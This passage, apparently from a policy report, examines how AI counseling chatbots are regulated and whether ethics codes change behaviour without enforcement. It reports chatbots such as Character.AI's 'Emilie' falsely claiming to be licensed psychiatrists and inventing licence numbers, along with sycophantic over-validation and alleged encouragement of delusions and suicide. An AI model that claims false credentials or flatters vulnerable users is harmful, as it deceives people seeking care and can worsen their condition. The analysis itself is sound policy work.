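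*Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between replies written by human therapists and by Llama 3.1, an older open model. Fifty-four clinicians rated replies to five invented patients with persistent physical symptoms, giving the model 4.00 out of 5 for overall quality and the therapists 3.96. The model scored somewhat higher for empathy (4.31 against 4.08) and slightly lower for helpfulness (3.85 against 3.93). Some clinicians found the model's replies generic, too empathetic or not challenging enough, complaints that also appear in the list of 15 violations. The therapists wrote in Danish and a translator kept their mistakes, which may have made their replies seem less polished and slightly lowered their ratings.

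Some of the faults that matter most in a session appear only over many replies. Twenty long, warm answers in a row leave the client little room to speak, even if each one may seem generous. *A quantitative comparison of AI and human therapists during simulated therapy* analyzed 103 sessions with AI-generated clients. The AI therapists used more words than the human ones, took fewer turns, and matched the client's mood and meaning more closely. The counts support the practitioners' complaint about overlong replies, and the close matching is consistent with over-validation.

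Ratings also depend on the rater. In the same study, raters with experience of therapy could reliably tell which sessions were AI-led and disliked the AI therapist, while inexperienced raters couldn't tell and preferred it. Some of the dislike may be prejudice, since PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* reports that the models' advantage in empathy ratings disappeared once people learned that a machine had written the text. But if inexperienced users really do like the long, agreeable replies that experts criticise, they would rarely report them to a complaints system for AI counselors.

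## Who can act against an AI counselor

Anyone who wants to stop a bad AI counselor has to act against the company that runs it, because a chatbot has no licence for a board to suspend. A court can order the company to change its product, a state agency can fine it, and a user can sue it for damages. States and users have begun to try all three, but most of their cases are unresolved.

### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

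On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine, which licenses the state's physicians, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Governor Shapiro's administration called the suit the first enforcement action of its kind announced by an American governor.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The investigator wrote about feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When the investigator asked if it could assess whether medication would help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London,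 practised for seven years and registered in Britain. It also claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

The board is relying on the state's Medical Practice Act, which doesn't mention AI. The Act bars anyone without a licence from practising medicine, claiming to practise it, or using a title to suggest that they are authorised to. The law firm Cooley (2026) thinks this sets a low bar, because a false claim to a licence may be enough even if no medical care took place. The board also doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt or that Emilie's advice was bad. Its account of the conversation doesn't suggest that the advice was bad, since a competent psychiatrist might well have mentioned depression too.

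The board is seeking an injunction, which is a court order to stop the unlawful practice, and a preliminary injunction that would apply while the case continues. An injunction would change what the characters can claim in future but would not penalise the company for past conversations.

*Pennsylvania sues Character.AI* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company declined to comment on the lawsuit but said it posts disclaimers that its characters are not real people and that users should treat what they say as fiction. According to Dechert (2026), another law firm, the company argues that a user who knows a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. This argument would work better against a user seeking damages than against the board, which doesn't have to show that anyone relied on Emilie. Cooley warns that the disclaimers could even count against a company, as evidence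 that it knew the law.

A lawyer quoted by TechTarget expected Character.AI to use a different defence, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Users create the characters on Character.AI, so the defence might cover the description of Emilie. The defence fits the licence number less well, because the company's own model produced that number during the conversation.

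The court does not appear to have ruled on any of this before Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

### False licences on other sites

Emilie was not an isolated case. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* (White, 2026) describes how the news organisation Spotlight PA tried to repeat the state's investigation with a list of ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter chose or created a doctor character, described some symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Bots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi) gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

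Some of the five cases are worse than others. The Replika character at first said it couldn't give medical advice, and produced a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A user who supplies that lie is unlikely to be fooled by it. By contrast, any user could find Talkie's "Dr. Jenna", which had more than 37,000 "connectors".

A suspicious user who looks up a made-up licence number may discover that it is fake, but looking up a real doctor's number would lead to a real physician. The broadcaster WNEP reported that a bot had given it a real doctor's number, according to a list of press coverage published by the Shapiro Administration.

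### State laws on AI therapy

Pennsylvania had to use an old law because it had no law on chatbots. Other states have passed chatbot laws since 2025. The table covers ten of them and gives the dates when the newer ones take effect.

| State law | What it restricts | Who enforces it | Penalty | Does it let users sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 1806 (2025) | Offering AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional | Department that licenses professionals | Up to $10,000 per violation | No |
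| Nevada AB 406 (2025) | Offering AI that does a mental health professional's work, or claiming that it can | Public health division | Up to $15,000 per violation | No |
| Utah HB 452 (2025) | Mental health chatbots that don't disclose they are AI, and some uses of advertising and users' data | Consumer protection division | Up to $2,500 per violation | No |
| California AB 489 (January 2026) | AI that implies its advice comes from a licensed human | The relevant licensing board | Depends on the profession's existing law | No |
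| Tennessee SB 1580 (July 2026) | AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional | Attorney general and users | $5,000 per violation | Yes |
| Maine LD 2082 (July 2026) | Offering therapy, including through AI, without a licensed professional | Attorney general, as an unfair trade practice | Not given | Not given |
| Vermont (passed June 2026) | The same, with an exception for approved research | Not given | Not given | Not given |
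| Rhode Island S 2197 (January 2027) | Much the same as Maine | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Oregon SB 1546 (January 2027) | Companion chatbots that don't disclose they are AI, or don't detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help | Users, through the courts | $1,000 per violation | Yes |
| Idaho S 1297 (July 2027) | Chatbots without disclosures or a response to crises | Attorney general | Up to $1,000 per violation and $500,000 per operator | No |

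Some of these entries are better sourced than others. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the Oregon penalty, and JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) confirms that users can sue in both Oregon and Tennessee. The Tennessee amount comes from a vendor's blog, Appalach-AI's *Tennessee Bans AI Mental Health Chatbots*, and the Idaho amount comes from a wiki, AI Law Wiki's *AI & Law News for April 1, 2026* (2026).

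Published counts of these laws differ because sources define a ban differently. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Tennessee may not belong on that list, because Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) describes its law as covering only AI that advertises or represents itself as a qualified professional. An April map in MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) includes Utah and Idaho, which regulate these chatbots without banning them. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* also counts seven states, but it covers 2026 laws on consumer chatbots in general. Two of Ruder's states passed their laws in 2025, so the two lists must differ.

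A ban on offering therapy covers more than a ban on using a therapist's title. In Tennessee, a company could apparently sell an AI counselor as long as nobody presented it as a qualified professional. Maine and Vermont forbid companies to offer therapy unless a professional provides it, whatever they call the software. Vermont does let professionals use AI tools that comply with health privacy law if they review and approve the services first (Digital Health Insights, 2026).

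Several of these laws also bind therapists, who do have a licence to lose. In Maine, a therapist who uses AI for support must take full responsibility for everything it produces, according to Orrick's *Maine*. Rhode Island therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, according to Orrick's *Rhode Island*, and their board can discipline those who do in the usual way. The laws have much less precedent behind them when no therapist is involved.

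None of these trackers and summaries mentions a fine or order issued under a state AI therapy law. Most of the ten laws are too new for this to mean much. As of December 2026, three had not taken effect and two had been in force for less than six months. But the Illinois and Nevada bans are more than a year old, and the lack of reported penalties there may mean that companies are complying or that nobody is checking.

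### California gives the job to its boards

California's AB 489 is unusual because it gives licensing boards power over software companies. State law already barred unlicensed people from using protected titles and terms. AB 489 applies those rules to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the terms in its advertising or functionality, and treats each use as a separate violation. The Board of Psychology could therefore act against a company whose chatbot claimed to be a psychologist.

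It may struggle to do so with only a handful of analysts. In May 2026 its enforcement committee discussed a staff report on complaints about AI. Phillips doesn't say how many complaints there were, but reports that the committee thought staff most needed training on AI and better communication with other states. Better communication makes sense because one chatbot can serve clients in all 50 states, whereas a psychologist usually practises in one or two.

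The committee also considered SB 903, a bill that would stop unlicensed people and companies from offering therapy through AI. It would require therapists to get clear consent before using AI to record or transcribe sessions. It would also let the Department of Consumer Affairs, the boards' parent agency, investigate violations and impose civil penalties. The committee thought these provisions would protect consumers adequately.

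In mid-August, when California's SB 903 was still before the legislature, Ibarra (2026) described it in *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* as a ban on advertising chatbots as therapy, with added rules for AI in formal health care. Ruder's November list of states with bans doesn't include California, which suggests that the bill failed or that lawmakers narrowed it, but a list in a trade magazine doesn't prove either.

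### Lawsuits over what chatbots say

State attorneys general don't need licensing law to sue a company for misleading consumers. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) identifies Kentucky's case against Character Technologies, filed in January 2026, as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Kentucky, which also sued the company's two founders, alleges that the company preys on children and leads them to harm themselves.

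The suits against OpenAI are more relevant to ordinary counseling, because ChatGPT does not usually claim to be a therapist. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They cite conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

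In these cases, the states allege in part that the product was falsely presented as safe. To prove this, they will have to show what ChatGPT told people and argue that it was dangerous. A court could end up examining the quality of an AI counselor's replies much more closely than a licensing board usually examines a therapist's.

Attorneys general have also complained about over-validation directly. A letter on the Iowa Attorney General's website warns 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Replika, about a rise in sycophantic outputs. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a similar appeal in 2025 about the danger these outputs pose to children and vulnerable people. A letter can't compel a company to act, but it could make it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know about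 the problem.

Users and their families can sue. In the best-known case, a Florida mother alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had pushed her teenage son to kill himself. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. The judge refused, and was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. FIRE, which campaigns for free speech, considers the judge's analysis cursory. Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, so there will be no verdict on whether the chatbot caused the death.

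Whether free speech protections cover chatbot output remains an open question, and the answer could limit every attempt to regulate what chatbots say. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, one side argues that people should be able to create works without fearing that a jury will blame them for the harmful behaviour of a tiny part of their audience. Law professor Mary Anne Franks replies that even if the output is speech, the constitution does not protect all speech, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

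### Federal agencies

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could, in principle, review an AI counselor before it reached the public. Under federal law, software intended to diagnose or treat a disease can be a medical device. Companies can't avoid the law just by calling the software something else, because the FDA also looks at how they designed and advertised it and what it tells people. Software for general wellness is exempt. A chatbot that gives tips on managing stress would probably be exempt, but one that asks about symptoms and suggests a diagnosis might not be.

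The FDA has left chatbots almost entirely to the states so far. Cooley attributes this to timing and limited resources, and thinks the agency already has the authority it needs. If the FDA used that authority, a company might have to show that its counselor was safe and effective, which is more than most state laws on AI therapy require.

The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into Character Technologies and six other chatbot providers. *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* (White, 2026) reports that the commission is asking how the companies measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers. The inquiry comes closer to addressing quality than anything in the Pennsylvania petition, but it does not penalize the companies.

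### What bankruptcy does to the claims

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, blaming high costs and potential liabilities from lawsuits. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself.

Under US bankruptcy law, the filing pauses most private lawsuits against the company. Families with claims have to seek a share of the remaining money alongside other creditors. They can usually continue to sue other defendants, such as founders or investors, unless the court extends the pause to them. State governments can generally continue cases that protect public safety, although they can't collect money outside the bankruptcy. Pennsylvania should be able to pursue its injunction, although the company may soon no longer be the right defendant.

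Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had won its platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Section 363 often lets a buyer acquire a business free of claims against the seller. If that happens here, the service could continue under a new owner while the people it allegedly harmed divide what remains of the sale price after other creditors are paid.

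On 14 October, 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking the court to consider their concerns in any sale of Character.AI. Talks between several states and the company had failed before the bankruptcy, and only Kentucky's attorney general had sued, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states want the buyer to remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers, check users' ages properly, add safeguards for crises and stop making misleading claims about safety. They point out that the company's existing limits on chats with minors are voluntary, so a new owner could drop them.

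They also worry about the conversations themselves, some of which contain what users said about their mental health. A therapist's client files stay confidential when the therapist retires, but these transcripts are among the things for sale. Bot Mutiny reports that bankruptcy law's main privacy safeguard applies only if a company promised not to transfer users' data, and that Character.AI's policy made no such promise. The company says users' data will go to the buyer, except data belonging to people under 18.

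### Laws on large AI developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so they might seem to offer another route. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the New York law takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold set by an amendment in March, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026).

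These laws barely apply to counseling. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving particular dangers, such as help with making weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The RAISE Act also covers large-scale disasters. If a model encouraged 60 people to kill themselves in separate conversations and they did, the deaths would probably not qualify under SB 53, because they would not result from a single incident or one of the listed dangers. The small companies behind many therapy apps are also below the revenue threshold.

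### Titles or quality

Seven of the ten laws in the table mainly restrict who can offer therapy or what a chatbot can claim to be, and the Pennsylvania case has the same focus. So licensing boards and the laws written specifically for AI therapy mostly regulate what a chatbot claims to be, not the quality of what it says.

The pattern is weaker elsewhere. The suits against OpenAI and the families' cases both concern dangerous replies. A growing number of laws also regulate companion chatbots, which are built for friendship or emotional conversation. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with such laws by mid-2026, though it names only eleven. Some of these laws require a chatbot to direct users in crisis to the 988 helpline.

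Even these laws tend to require only what a regulator can check without a clinical expert. In Oregon, a court could establish from a transcript whether the chatbot referred a suicidal user to help, without having to decide whether the preceding 40 replies had made that user feel worse.

There is still a good case for title rules. A false claim to a licence is easy to prove, and it is wrong whatever one thinks of the rest of the conversation. People who think advice comes from a psychiatrist may also trust it more and put off seeing a real one. The Spotlight PA test suggests that companies can obey a title rule without making their chatbots less helpful, since three of the most popular chatbots passed. Delaware has gone further and prohibited any "nonhuman entity" from using titles such as doctor or registered nurse.

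One objection is that a chatbot can do harm without using the title. ChatGPT passed the Spotlight PA test, yet nine attorneys general are suing over it. The over-validation that testers found does not depend on a false licence, and a user with delusions may be just as convinced by a chatbot that calls itself a friend. If Character.AI removed every therapist and psychiatrist, its users could still describe the same symptoms to its other characters.

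Broader bans on AI therapy don't fully solve this. They cover companies that sell an AI therapist, but may not cover a general chatbot if its developer never markets it for mental health. That could leave people with the products that nobody designed or tested for counseling. Losing the specialised models might not matter much at present, because they have often done worse than general ones in tests, but a ban would also stop a company from offering a specialised model that did better.

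Utah is trying to avoid this problem through an agreement with ElizaChat, a mental health app, under a state law that gives companies some regulatory flexibility if they operate on agreed terms. This lets the state set conditions before anything goes wrong, but it also has to be willing to enforce them against a company it has chosen to work with.

### Complaints and audits

Pennsylvania has created a complaint form, hotline and email address for chatbots that may be practising without a licence, along with a task force of 12 employees. The system received 18 complaints in roughly its first three months. California's psychology board receives about 100 a month, in a state with three times the population. The Pennsylvania system was new, and few people may have heard of it. Its name, "Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot", also suggests that it is for complaints about false credentials. Someone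 whose chatbot had agreed for a month that the neighbours were spying on them would have no reason to think the form covered their problem, even if they realised something was wrong.

A broader channel could accept complaints about any harmful mental health advice and ask for the transcript, which most users could supply. Investigators would then avoid the usual difficulty of choosing between a client's account and a therapist's. The channel would still depend on users or their families recognising the harm.

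Other proposals would give regulators more power over the product. More than 70 organisations support the People-First Model Chatbot Bill, a template for state laws. It would treat chatbots as products, set standards for liability and let attorneys general write safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. A New York bill, S7263A, would stop companies from escaping liability by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot, and would set penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The state senate passed it in May 2026, after an amendment removed users' right to sue.

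One advantage of audits is that they don't require a complaint. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). But the law is similar to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so its auditors may never look at a counseling conversation. In an audit of AI counselors, clinicians would need to read a random sample of real conversations, with users' consent, or test the models in long simulated ones. The audit would also need to cover small companies, some of which would struggle to pay for it.

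## Whether codes change what people do without enforcement

Until somebody audits AI counselors, their users have to rely largely on rules that developers write for their own models. Human professions have had written rules for much longer, and researchers have tried to measure whether people follow them when nobody punishes a breach. There is little evidence that a code alone improves behaviour. But most studies are too small or artificial to rule out a modest benefit, and some honesty oaths seem to make people more honest.

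A code could change what therapists do without sanctions in several ways. Suppose a therapist suspects that a friend at the same clinic is sleeping with a client. The therapist can learn from the code that psychologists should try to resolve a colleague's misconduct informally, and take further action if that isn't appropriate. Seeing the rule again might prompt the therapist to act instead of putting it off. When confronting the friend, the therapist can cite the code as well as personal disapproval. If the therapist's teachers built their courses around the code, stepping in may feel like a normal part of the job.

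### Knowing the rule and acting on it

Knowing what a code requires may not be enough to make people follow it. In a 1986 study by Bernard and Jara, clinical psychology graduate students were given the relevant parts of the APA's code and two invented cases, according to Piette (1994), in *The Ethical Decision Making of Clinical Psychology Graduate Students*. In one case, a friend and fellow student had a drinking problem. In the other, the friend was sexually involved with a client. The students picked which of five responses the code required, and then which they would probably choose in real life. In both cases, at least half said they would do less than they had said they should.

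Bernard, Murphy and Little repeated the experiment in 1987 with practising clinicians, and Piette later ran a version with 71 graduate students from eight programmes in the Chicago area.

| Study | Participants | Who had misbehaved | Share who would do less than they should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernard and Jara, 1986 | Graduate students | A friend and fellow student | At least 50% in both cases |
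| Bernard, Murphy and Little, 1987 | Practising clinicians | A colleague | 37% (sex with a client), 26% (drinking) |
| Piette, 1994 | Graduate students | A new client's previous therapist | 14% (sexual advances and drinking combined) |

The size of the gap seems to depend on how the researchers set up the case. Bernard and Jara asked students to answer "pragmatically" and reminded them that the offender was a friend, which may have encouraged them to admit they would do less. In Piette's version, the offender was a stranger. Piette's students also set themselves an easier standard, since about 61% of their answers were to explain to the client how to make an ethics complaint, which doesn't require confronting or reporting anyone.

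Loyalty to friends doesn't fully explain why people say they would do less than they should. *Willingness To Apply Understood Ethical Principles* (Wilkins, McGuire and colleagues, 1990) varied whether the offender was the participant, a close friend, a colleague or an acquaintance. Participants again said they would do less than they should in three of the four cases, the exception being the one about confidentiality. But they chose stricter responses when the offender was closer to them. It isn't clear whether the participants were professional clinicians, as the abstract suggests, or graduate students, as Piette describes them.

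A 1991 study by Smith and colleagues used ten dilemmas and, in four of them, found a gap between what participants said they should do and what they said they would do. The four included sex with a client and insurance fraud. According to Piette, participants who would do what they should tended to justify their choice by citing the law or the code. Those who would do less than they should more often gave other reasons, which could include intuition, money or fear of a supervisor. Piette looked for the same pattern among students and didn't find it, but only ten of them showed a gap between the two answers.

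These experiments show that knowing a rule is often not enough to make people follow it. They can't show that the code had no effect, because every participant in the Bernard and Jara and Piette experiments received it, and the students might have done even less without it.

Piette also asked students to rank their three main reasons for what they would do. Of the students, 90% included protecting the client's rights and 65% included upholding a code of ethics. Only 11% chose protecting their reputation, 4% being sued by the other therapist, and 3% being sued by the client. If the students were right about their own motives, fear of punishment had little influence on their choices. But people prefer to think of themselves as principled, and the list didn't include discipline by a licensing board. The students were also deciding what to do about someone else's misconduct, and fear of losing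 a licence may matter much more to a therapist tempted to break a rule.

### Objecting to what real colleagues do

Surveys about real colleagues avoid some of the problems of invented cases. gradPSYCH (2011), a magazine for psychology students, describes a survey of 321 trainees in clinical, counseling and school psychology. Almost half had noticed a fellow trainee behaving unethically or giving poor care, but only 30% acted on their concerns. They were more likely to report a romantic relationship with a client or drug and alcohol abuse than a less clear-cut problem with competence.

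Counselors' disciplinary records show a similar pattern, with far more breaches of clear rules than judgements about the quality of care. Trainees apparently hesitate over the same cases that boards find hard to prove. They can object to sex with a client as a definite breach, but when the problem is competence, they wonder whether they know better than the therapist.

Physicians seem more willing to report. *The opioid‐impaired provider* cites a 2010 survey of 2,038 physicians, 17% of whom knew of an impaired colleague. About two-thirds of that group had reported the colleague. However, over a third of all the physicians surveyed did not agree that physicians should report impaired colleagues. Their reasons included fear of retribution, a belief that somebody else would do it, and an expectation that reporting would lead to either no action or excessive punishment.

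A therapist who raises a colleague's mistake may be ignored. The therapists interviewed for *How psychotherapists handle treatment errors* favoured discussing mistakes with colleagues, but some had dealt with colleagues who refused to reflect on their own. A code can support a therapist who raises a mistake, but if the colleague won't listen, the therapist can only drop the matter or take it to someone with power over the colleague.

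### Sex with clients after the ban

Sexual contact with clients looks like the best example of a code that worked. After the APA explicitly banned it in 1977, the share of male psychologists who admitted to it in surveys fell from about 12% to under 4% within a decade or so.

The timing is consistent with the ban having worked, but the reported rate fell suspiciously fast. The questions generally covered a therapist's whole career, so a psychologist who had sex with a client in 1972 should still have answered yes in 1988. Even if every male psychologist obeyed the ban from 1979 onwards, and offenders left the profession no faster than anyone else, newcomers would have had to make up about 70% of the men by 1988 for the rate to drop from 12% to 3.5%. That seems too many, even for a growing profession, so part of the fall probably comes from less honest answers or from differences between the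 surveys, such as their wording and who replied.

In the same period, patients sued, insurers restricted cover for sexual misconduct, some states made sex with clients a crime, and research made the harm harder to deny. Any of these could also have deterred therapists. There is no series of national surveys from before 1977 to show whether the rate was already falling.

Comparing professions doesn't help much in judging whether codes work without enforcement. The rule against sex with patients is much older for psychiatrists than for psychologists, because psychiatrists are physicians and the ancient Hippocratic oath includes a promise not to do it. Yet in surveys published in 1986, male psychiatrists were almost as likely as male psychologists to report having had sex with patients. The oath had not prevented it, though nobody knows how many psychiatrists would have done it without the oath.

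The ban is also a poor test of whether a code changes behaviour without enforcement, because boards had begun to discipline psychologists for sexual misconduct. Even if the 1977 rule changed behaviour, that may have been because psychologists could lose their licences for breaking it.

### Codes at work

Researchers have studied companies' codes more than therapists' codes. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, combined about 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work, treating the existence of a code and its enforcement as separate variables. Simply having a code had no detectable effect on unethical choices, but employees made fewer of them where the organisation enforced its code.

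This is probably the best evidence that a code needs enforcement, but *Good apples in good barrels* notes that the finding on enforcement comes from a limited number of studies. Companies that enforce their codes may also differ in other ways, for instance by hiring more carefully or having more honest managers. The finding on codes alone is weaker evidence against codes than it seems. Nearly every large company has a code, so researchers have few companies without one for comparison, and the companies with codes include some where nobody has read them.

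The meta-analysis also gives a reason to be cautious about vignettes. Several factors predicted people's behavior better than they predicted people's stated intentions. The questionnaires therefore understated the effects of these factors, although one might expect real temptation to weaken those effects.

*Good apples in good barrels* found that conscientious people responded more to enforcement than others did. This is a problem for the deterrence argument, because the people a board most needs to deter may be the least conscientious.

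Companies can support a code in ways other than punishment. Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, examined a code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers backed it. Together with the existence of a code, these factors explained 32% of the variation in the unethical behaviour that employees had observed. This is consistent with managers' support making a difference but doesn't prove it, since employees at a badly run company might both see more misconduct and rate their managers' communication poorly.

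A code's wording may also affect whether people follow it. Kellogg Insight's *Is Your Company's Code of Conduct Encouraging … Misconduct?* describes research by Maryam Kouchaki and colleagues that linked codes written in communal language to more rule-breaking. Kouchaki suggests that readers of a warm, friendly code expect the company to forgive them for violations. If this is right, employees read a code partly for clues about what will happen if they break it, even when it doesn't mention punishment.

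### An experiment with software developers

An experiment can separate the effect of a code from everything else about a workplace, which surveys of companies can't do. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional association in computing, and saw a short version of the code. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

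All participants then decided what to do in 11 situations, such as whether to take code home on a personal drive or write software to cheat an emissions test. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any situation, among either the students or the professionals.

The experiment found no effect, but it was too small to rule out quite a useful one. With about 50 professionals in each group, it had a good chance of detecting only very large differences, of roughly 27 percentage points or more. In one case about intellectual property, 71% of professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those who did not. On its own, that gap would have passed the usual test of significance, but the researchers corrected for running many tests because one such result can easily arise by chance among so many comparisons.

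In other situations, the ACM code had almost no room to improve students' choices. More than nine in ten students in both groups refused to take the source code home. Both groups had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the ACM's text adds to general encouragement to behave well.

News may have had more influence than the code. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen emissions scandal would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers suggest that examples of real consequences could influence developers more effectively. But they didn't randomize who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such stories may already care more about ethics.

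McNamara and colleagues list six earlier studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. Their own study also found no significant effect, but its result is too imprecise to outweigh the six that did.

### Honour codes, reminders and oaths

Some American colleges have an honour code, under which students promise not to cheat and often sit exams unsupervised. In large surveys in the early 1990s, Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño found that students at these colleges admitted to less cheating than students elsewhere. The strongest predictor of cheating was how much of it students saw among their peers, which suggests that the code helps mainly where students believe others are following it. But honest students may be more likely to choose these colleges, and most honour codes come with penalties, so they are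 not really codes without enforcement. *Honor and consequence* found that students who thought their institution enforced its honour code rated its ethical climate more highly, but the study measured opinions rather than cheating.

*Cheating, Ethics, and Graduate Training in Professional Psychology* describes a real incident in which graduate students in professional psychology broke an honour system by cheating on a test. The students were training for a profession with its own ethics code, though one incident can't show how often this happens.

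A code might also work by reminding people of standards they already accept. The best-known evidence comes from a 2008 experiment by Mazar, Amir and Ariely, who asked 229 people to write down either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school. The participants then searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to ten. Two participants, chosen at random, would win $10 for every grid they reported solving. Some kept their worksheets, so nobody could check their claims.

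When people could cheat, those who had recalled books claimed to have solved an average of 4.22 grids, and those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77. People who had to hand in their worksheets solved about three, whichever list they had written. Recalling the Commandments seemed to have eliminated cheating.

Ten years later, 25 laboratories repeated the experiment. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) based its main analysis on 4,674 students at the 19 laboratories that met the criteria. Those who could cheat claimed to have solved 0.11 more grids after recalling the Commandments than after recalling books. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, so a reduction close to the original 1.45 is very unlikely in this setting. The reminder did not have a larger effect in samples that were more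 religious.

However, hardly anyone in the replication seems to have cheated. Among people who had recalled books, those who could cheat claimed to have solved only 0.15 more grids than those who couldn't, compared with 1.16 in the original study. Because there was so little cheating to prevent, the replication discredits the original result but doesn't show that reminders fail when people are strongly tempted.

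The evidence for oaths is stronger. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested 21 oaths in a game where participants could keep more money by evading tax. The preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, reports 21,506 participants in Britain and the United States. Ten oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no significant effect. Experts could not predict which oaths would work best, though they guessed better than the public.

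This is the strongest evidence here that words can change behaviour without a threat of punishment, because the experiment was large and used real money. But an oath is a personal promise made just before the temptation, whereas a therapist may agree to an ethics code on joining an association and face a difficult case 15 years later. The game also lasted only minutes. A therapist can become too close to a client over many months, and no single moment may seem like the time to recall a promise.

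### The chance of getting caught

Criminologists such as Daniel Nagin have generally concluded that a higher chance of getting caught deters people more than a harsher punishment does. Most of the research is on ordinary crime, so it may not fully apply to professionals, who have careers to lose and may plan further ahead.

Boards are badly placed to make punishment certain. In Pope and Vetter's survey, only 12% of the patients who had been sexually involved with an earlier therapist made a formal complaint. If half of those complaints had led to discipline, a therapist would have faced about a 6% chance of it for each client involved. The penalty is severe, often the loss of a licence. Therapists who miss required courses are much more likely to be caught, but the penalty is usually modest. If certainty matters most, boards are probably better at getting therapists to attend courses than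 at stopping them from exploiting clients.

Therapists may overestimate their risk of being disciplined, however, so a rarely used penalty could still deter them. They read about colleagues who lost their licences, and few know that California's psychology board formally disciplines only two or three people for every hundred complaints.

Harsher penalties could make detection less likely. The physicians who expected a report to bring excessive punishment gave that as a reason for not reporting. A profession that relies on colleagues to report each other might therefore learn of more problems if it responded first with treatment or supervision instead of suspension.

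There is much less evidence on whether discipline improves later behaviour. Studies have found that physicians who have been disciplined by a medical board are far more likely than other physicians to be disciplined later. But they may have been riskier to begin with, and their boards may have watched them more closely afterwards, so the finding doesn't mean that discipline failed.

To find out whether discipline works, researchers would need to compare similar practitioners who received different penalties, for example because one board was stricter than another. They would also need a measure of conduct other than further discipline, such as clients' reports. No such study of therapists seems to exist. Nor does anyone appear to have tested whether disciplining one therapist makes others in the same state behave better, which is the effect a deterrence argument depends on.

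### From vignettes to the therapy room

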